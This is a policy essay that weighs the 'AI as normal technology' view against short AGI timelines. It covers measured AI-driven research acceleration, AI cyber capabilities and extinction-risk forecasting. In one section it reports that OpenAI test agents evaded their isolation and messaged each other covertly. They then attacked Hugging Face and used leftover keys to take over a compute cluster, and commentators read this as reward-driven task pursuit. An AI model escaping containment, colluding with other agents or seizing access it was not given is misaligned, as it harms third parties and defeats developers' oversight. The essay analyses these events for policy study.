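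Newman reduces the normal technology view to two claims. The first is a prediction that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The second is that people will choose to resist the temptation to take humans out of the process. A ministry that plans on this view is therefore relying, rather boldly, on rival AI companies to keep human supervision even when it slows them down.

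### The answer that the limits are external

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide why they say so little about recursive self-improvement in their essay. They do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because external limits apply to building powerful AI as well as to deploying it. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of the delay. They also argue that earlier technologies have taken many of the easy gains, so AI seldom speeds up the parts of a job that hold it back. They expect competition to absorb much of the gain in legal services, where both sides in a lawsuit may file twice as many documents if they can draft them twice as fast.

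These are good examples of limits on deployment, but they do not show that a company would struggle to build a much better model. The AI Futures Project could accept all of them and still expect superintelligence inside a laboratory by the early 2030s. It would then have to explain how that system would get an aviation authority to replace its equipment. Its reply offers little on this beyond the suggestion that AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

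A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI is still limited by computing power. Training and testing require chips, electricity and money, and a research team with twice as many ideas needs more computing power to test them all. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

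An AI laboratory must also run experiments, but it can run them much faster than a drug company can. A small training experiment may take a few hours and needs no approval from outside the company, while a clinical trial takes years and needs patients.

A laboratory can partly avoid the limit set by the need for data from use. Its own programmers and researchers use its models all day, so it can see where the models fail at programming and research without waiting for customers. But it cannot learn this way how a hospital discharges patients or how a tax office handles appeals. Self-improvement might therefore produce an AI that excels at AI research long before it produces one that can dependably administer a hospital.

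Customers' habits, licences for medical devices and the slow reorganisation of other firms hardly affect work inside AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer therefore gives much stronger reason to expect slow economic effects than slow progress in AI itself.

### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

The fullest public evidence on AI doing AI research comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, so the figure relies on AI ratings of AI work. The share of work at the next level up, which appears to mean tasks that AI completes with full autonomy, was 0%.

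In a reply the same month, Narayanan argued that people were reading too much into the chart. He said that handing a task to AI does not automate the whole process around it, and that automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. He expects software to be the precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need programmers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He thinks people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

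Narayanan also described a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if scientists all consult similar models and their ideas converge. An AI company might then publish more internal results each month without getting any closer to a new method. The worry is plausible, but Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether it will affect AI companies.

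Narayanan's own group tested AI on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Narayanan's argument does not depend on this finding, because he accepts that developers could soon overcome the agents' weaknesses in judgment and creativity. OpenAI's results also show that people are still needed. The company said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

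Other figures from Anthropic look more dramatic. In a prospectus filed on 2 November, it said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that a large rise in code need not bring an equal rise in research progress. A simple case shows why. Suppose researchers spend a share s of their time on coding, and their other work cannot go any faster. Even if code became free and instant, their useful output could rise by a factor of at most

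1 / (1 − s)

If they spend half their time coding, they can gain at most a doubling. A 45-fold rise in code would then be mostly code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as tests of unpromising ideas. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and individual speed is not the same as the speed of the whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey.

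### METR's measurement of the pace

METR published better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

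The estimate draws on a composite of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the causes add up, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

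*Iron Makes Iron*, from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some critics replied that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding does not fully answer this objection. METR found that training compute did not start growing faster, but progress could still depend on ever larger spending, and the faster pace might end if the money ran out.

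The result also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR itself warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, and that tasks which are easy to check may exaggerate the real improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier criticism of benchmarks applies fully here.

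The range matters for planning. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take about nine years at 1.1 times that rate, five at twice the rate and three and a half at 2.9 times. A labour ministry could cope with losing one year from its timetable much more easily than with losing six.

Outsiders cannot narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating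 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Five days later, Anthropic went further than METR had. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and that the trend look likely to bring further acceleration.

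In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted August report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), citing the filing, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

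Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. Only a day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. So the announcement is a well-informed company's forecast and adds no new measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

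Anthropic does have a reason for acting on expectations. Benchmark scores come out only after the research that produced them is finished, and the company admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. A government that relies on published results will notice even later, because it lacks the developer's data.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. For self-improvement to keep accelerating, each new model has to raise the pace again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimated that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

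A simplified version of the problem shows what such an estimate implies. Suppose that every 1% improvement in AI leads, through AI's help with research, to a further improvement of r%, which leads to another of r² %, and so on. If r is below 1, the total comes to

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The loop sustains itself only when r reaches 1. If the loop is now 5 to 10 times too weak for that, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial gain of 1% grows to between 1.11% and 1.25% before the loop fades. At r = 0.9, the same gain would grow to 10%, so a modest error in r changes the result far more when r is near 1 than when it is low.

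Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR, which could see scores for models Anthropic had not released, later found evidence against this, at least at that company. Its findings do not establish how strong the feedback loop is. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A government would probably need that analysis to choose between Naam's estimate and a much shorter timeline.

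*Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes the everyday use of a technology to produce more of itself from the danger that AI will control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. Narayanan draws a similar line. He wrote in September that people could lose control of the process if self-improvement became a closed loop, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. This gives self-improvement more weight than the 2025 guide did, which treated it mainly as a side issue. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

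### Mathematics, where results need no customers

Mathematics shows how fast AI can progress when almost no practical steps, such as recruiting patients or retraining staff, delay a result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same model produced what OpenAI claimed in September was a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, lists a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, among the results and reports OpenAI's warning that proofs not checked by computer could contain errors.

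In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, and he bases much of his reasoning on mathematics. In an earlier essay that Noahpinion quotes, he wrote that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. He presumably meant the Navier–Stokes claim, which he stated with more certainty than a company's announcement deserves. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both have many easy gains that someone persistent enough could find.

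The mathematical results do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect rapid progress where mistakes are harmless and a computer can check the answer, as with AlphaZero and chess. The short-timeline case depends on whether AI research is also like that. It partly is, because a program can score a new model automatically. But each test of a new training method uses expensive computing power, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The score may also be a poor measure of usefulness, whereas checking a proof establishes whether it is correct.

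Even Patel accepts part of the sceptics' case. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and he does not think GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast therefore depends on developers giving models those abilities within a few years.

### What the short forecasts predict

Several forecasts put the decisive events even sooner. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. Mowshowitz wrote after METR's report that a naive extrapolation could put full self-improvement less than a year away. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

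Recent surprises have made these forecasts somewhat more credible. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. But the number of AI workers is a poor guide to progress if they all compete for the same chips, and an extrapolation from one year of one company's scores could easily be wrong.

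All these dates also refer to events inside AI companies. A finance ministry would have to add the time that courts, hospitals and ordinary firms take to change, which could be long even if Patel is right about 2030.

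## Harms that do not wait for adoption

A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it gets access. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noting that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A government therefore cannot infer from their forecast of slow effects on jobs that cyberattacks will also grow slowly.

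On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" relies on the argument that a new capability can help defenders more than attackers, and that a society can shift this offence-defence balance further towards defenders by investing in its defences. An energy ministry that accepts everything the paper says about diffusion still has to work out whether hackers could shut down its power stations next year.

### Why bug-finding tools ended up helping defenders

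Most programs contain flaws, and some flaws let an outsider read private data or take over a computer. A developer who finds such a flaw can publish a fix, called a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who finds the flaw first can exploit it until somebody notices. A tool that finds flaws can help either side, depending on who uses it sooner and more thoroughly.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would lead the program down each possible path. Anyone, including criminals, can download such tools for free, yet they became core tools of defence. Organisations that defend software largely paid for them, and a company has better access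 to its own systems than an intruder. It can test its code before release and fix the flaws it finds, leaving fewer for attackers who run the same tools later.

"AI as Normal Technology," the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, adds that Google's fuzzers found flaws in open-source software more effectively once the company had built language models into them. The reply argues that society has already gone through one shift to superhuman bug-finding without drastic measures, and questions whether language models call for any.

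The fuzzing precedent is weaker than it looks because finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Fuzzers could crash a program, but skilled people still had to write code to exploit the crash, enter a network and choose the next machine to attack. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 pointed to significant advances in writing such code and automating attacks, as well as in finding flaws.

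Better tools for both sides can also leave defenders worse off, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. Suppose an organisation takes p days to install a patch, and attackers take a days to work out from the published patch how to exploit the flaw. The organisation is then exposed for

max(0, p − a)

days. If a clinic takes 30 days and attackers take 20, the clinic is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the clinic changes nothing, it is exposed for 29. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow organisations works against them here, since a clinic with old equipment and no spare staff will be slow to install patches as well as slow to adopt AI.

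Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can gain an advantage over defenders for a time. In the early years of the internet, malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor say the balance was "completely upset" for a brief period, and think government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. Defenders recovered through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. They think AI might upset the balance again and see real risks for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

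How long the next disruption might last matters a lot to governments. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that defenders will "probably" have the advantage eventually, especially for phones, browsers and large internet services, which companies can patch easily. But it says a few years of constant hacks could come first, because cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to patch. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* is more pessimistic, predicting that many systems at places such as county water utilities and regional hospitals will stay unpatched for years.

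Defenders may not get much of a head start either. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a few large technology companies so they could strengthen their systems, an effort that Narayanan and Kapoor call important but insufficient. In June 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected comparable hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite such restrictions. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources for this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months.

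### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that some 70% of websites use, soon gave attackers and defenders a large practical test. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. In 2026, the security company Calif developed working attacks with help from an AI model. A person still decided where the model should look, according to a consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

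PHP's maintainers had planned a coordinated release, but the details leaked two days early, and they rushed out the fix on 21 October. Attackers tried to exploit the flaws within hours, so the value of a in the formula was close to zero. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution. Australia's signals intelligence agency also took down the site that carried its advice on the problem.

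About three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Exploiting the flaws on a live system had proved harder than demonstrating an attack. An organisation can therefore be exposed for days without being harmed, which the formula leaves out. But there may have been more break-ins, since nobody can monitor the whole internet and some are discovered late. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* describes attacks on one security company's products from 30 October onwards, in which intruders installed tools for hidden access and destruction. In November, PHP's maintainers patched 18 further flaws, including a critical one that another company had found with AI.

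On the whole, the episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Defensive researchers used AI to find old flaws before attackers did, and the damage seems to have been small. The damage might have been greater if a criminal group had run the same search in the summer, when no patch was available. PHP versions too old for official support never got an official fix.

Testing on a simulated network suggests that AI still struggles to attack industrial systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran Mythos on an imitation of the kind of network that controls machinery, and the model stalled, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*. The alliance, an industry association, considers the model strongest on widely used software and weakest on old or custom-built systems, which were rare in its training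 data. This gives the operator of an old power station only limited reassurance, because the alliance also warns that attackers who know such systems could supply the missing expertise.

The result also dates quickly, because developers have since released stronger models. In August, OpenAI said its model Astra might be the first to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities under the company's own rules, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

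### Thompson's objection about unforeseen dangers

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the forecast that AI will affect jobs slowly. He also considers a contest between attack and defence, such as locks against lockpicks, a normal result of new technology. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about unforeseen dangers. As they summarise his argument, AI's abilities emerge in ways that its developers cannot predict, so it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He would therefore let governments stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

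Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many good defences work regardless of where an attack comes from. Their 2025 essay uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer as from a thief, so training a model to refuse such requests will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. A filter on the victim's email account can catch the message whether a person, a familiar model or a model with surprising new abilities wrote it.

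"AI as Normal Technology" makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Even if AI makes the information easier to find, an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that nobody has written down. Authorities can intervene at those steps. Some of the delays that slow a drug company therefore also slow a terrorist, so the diffusion argument is more useful for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

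This answers Thompson well where a surprising capability leads to a familiar kind of attack. It helps less if the capability defeats the defences, because a government would then have to repair them after the danger appeared. How often that will happen depends partly on how predictable AI's abilities are, which experts disagree about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that current cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. IAPS describes Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, as a notable jump.

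Both descriptions could be true. A model's average score on hacking tests may rise smoothly while a particular ability, such as finding a way through a defence that everyone trusted, appears without warning. Thompson's argument depends only on such abilities appearing suddenly, so a smooth trend in average scores does not refute it.

### The claim that risks arise at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They inferred that the speed of progress in AI methods has no direct bearing on AI's effects. They considered that an agent might escape and copy itself, but classed this as a form of misalignment. They thought misalignment the most speculative of the catastrophic risks because organisations test a system on less important work before they trust it with anything serious. They argued that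 an agent that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never be trusted with serious work.

An incident in July 2026 tested this claim. In May and June, OpenAI had begun training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran agents in closed test environments and meant to keep most of them isolated from one another, but agents found a way to exchange messages. During a test of hacking ability, they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. One of the unreleased research models drove the attack.

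80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files took part in the attack. Most of the attackers stopped at once early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had used keys left behind by the first group to gain control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

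The harm was limited. Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but the company and its customers suffered no major damage. The agents also never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so OpenAI could still have shut them down if it had known what they were doing.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI, because it shifts responsibility onto the models while making them look powerful. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport warns against reading human motives into the agents' written reasoning, which is text that a language model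 generates in response to prompts. In one passage, an agent recognised that it was taking part in hacking and added "We should not". This doesn't establish that the agent had a guilty conscience, though it reads that way.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the same events as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways nobody intended. In its account, training rewards a model for completing tasks, so the model learns to do whatever completes them, including things its developers would have forbidden. Analysts cited in Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) were most troubled by the coordination among agents, which they thought significantly increased the risk of AI escaping human control.

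These explanations are compatible, because better isolation could have stopped agents that were pursuing their task in a harmful way. Khlaaf's diagnosis fits the normal technology view, since Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to give AI systems only the access they need and to monitor what they do. But ordinary engineering can prevent such incidents only if companies practise it while racing to build better models, and a diagnosis of what OpenAI should have done doesn't show whether other laboratories will do it.

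Whichever explanation is right, the harm occurred before OpenAI had released the model, let alone before any organisation had reorganised its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company deploys an agent as soon as it lets the agent run on a network. That definition would make their wording fit the case but weaken their argument, because they rely on hospitals, banks and regulators to test AI before trusting it with serious work, and none of these has any say over a training run inside a laboratory. They also assumed that people would decide how much access an AI system gets, but these agents gained access that no one had given them.

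The incident undermines the inference that progress in methods does not directly affect risk, because a weaker model would probably not have got into Hugging Face. But one incident without major damage does not refute a claim about where risks "primarily" arise.

Hugging Face's experience also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that making models useless for security work would deprive defenders of them while attackers trained their own tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release.

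### Official warnings about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and that they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get such capabilities. The statement uses "super intelligence", the administration's label for what most people call AI, which does not indicate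 how capable the models are.

The NSA sounded more alarmed on its own. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that it called the discoveries, together with future quantum computers, a "significant threat". Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems far faster than ordinary machines, and a powerful enough one might break much of today's encryption. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist such machines. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency did not claim anyone had broken the older methods.

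Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum methods. The company said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for the work. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the officials had this research in mind. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing on "a big deal" that he could not yet fully describe.

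Outside experts urged calm, saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). This follows ordinary security practice, in which whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and gives everyone else time to upgrade. Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more worrying lesson on his blog, thezvi, writing that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead.

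The public evidence cannot settle the matter, because the officials withheld the details that would show how serious the discoveries are. But it does show why Thompson's objection is hard to dismiss. Many separate defences rely on the same few encryption methods, so a discovery about one method could weaken many defences at once. An attacker would need only a description of the discovery, not the model that made it.

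Governments and companies replace encryption slowly. An executive order of June 2026 requires new key protection for the most important systems by 2030 and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A ministry that upgrades in 2030 cannot protect copies already taken of messages it sent in 2026.

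## Why the critics call planning for imminent AGI an error

Governments prepare for floods that may never come, so slow diffusion alone does not make planning for AGI a mistake. Critics must also show that the harms of the preparations outweigh the benefits, or that a government cannot justify them to the people they affect. Narayanan and Kapoor make both arguments, mainly against measures that restrict AI development. Others argue that the prospect of AGI draws money and attention away from existing problems.

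### Where the risk probabilities come from

A common way to judge a precaution is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can give a usable probability for the worst loss, human extinction caused by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to show whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine, or whether people would lose control of it.

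A precise model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how the frequency of impacts falls as size rises, and use that to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. These estimates are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and they don't address whether people could control AGI.

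Without past cases or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
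|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even when offered money for persuading others. A single average hides this spread of views. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, if nine forecasters say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the average is about 1%, a hundred times the estimate given by the first nine.

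A government might try to trust whoever has the best track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives an answer below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. If ε is the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart under a common scoring rule is on the order of

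1 / ε⁴

With ε at 0.01, that comes to a hundred million forecasts.

The number of questions is so large partly because the two people in the thought experiment forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was above 1%. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would then be enough, some 1,000 of them about rare events. So a habit of overstating small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other objection still stands, that skill at forecasting elections or epidemics may not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

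Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to estimate high, because anyone who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters' estimates might be too low. They find those reasons less persuasive, and they think that people who want to restrict freedom should have to defend their numbers. But an official choosing a policy needs to know about errors in both directions.

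The critique applies to less of government planning than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones and economic effects, and they ask for less justification when a government is preparing for economic disruption. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people check afterwards who predicted AI progress accurately. Her argument works well for milestones, because their outcomes can be checked. The critique therefore seriously weakens the case for a ban that depends on a 10% chance of extinction, but does much less to weaken the case for a retraining plan that depends on a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2030.

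### Reasons that people of differing beliefs can accept

A government that acts on a prediction owes people an explanation, especially when it makes them give something up. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This test applies to a licence requirement for AI developers, but not to extra money for defending hospitals against hackers, which restricts nobody.

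Narayanan and Kapoor think the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill shows that people care about the limits of state authority. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars and advocates of technological progress, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience many of them felt that the state was overstepping those limits. The supporters' reasons for the bill convinced only people who already shared their premises.

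The 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a historical example of the harm a badly justified restriction can do. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it would help criminals hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed that the software give the government access to encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption but greatly underestimated what everyone else would do with it.

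The AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their own tests consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination and eroding social trust, yet people disagree about these dangers as well, and nobody has a precise model of how AI affects trust. This is a fair complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that investigators can document discrimination by an existing program, while nobody can yet document a takeover by a future one. The principle would then require evidence of harm, which is easier to apply than requiring beliefs that everyone shares. It would also rule out action against any danger that gives no small warnings first.

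Another weakness of the principle is that it treats leaving AI companies alone as neutral. A government that leaves them alone is also acting on the controversial belief that their work is safe enough, and people who reasonably reject that belief still bear the risk. Liberal governments generally need a better reason to restrict someone than to leave them alone, but they also require firms to get permission to store explosives without waiting for an accident.

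A lot of planning for AGI, such as a finance ministry lowering its forecast of income tax revenue, doesn't limit anyone's freedom. The forecast may still be wrong, and the spending cuts that follow may hurt people, but the objection is then about accuracy and harm.

### Plans that still work if the premise is wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prefer robust policies, meaning ones that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be false. Helping clinics install security patches faster is robust because clinics need it whether or not AGI is near. Moving all advanced AI research into one government laboratory would look wise if superintelligence were three years away, but would leave the country with a state monopoly if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

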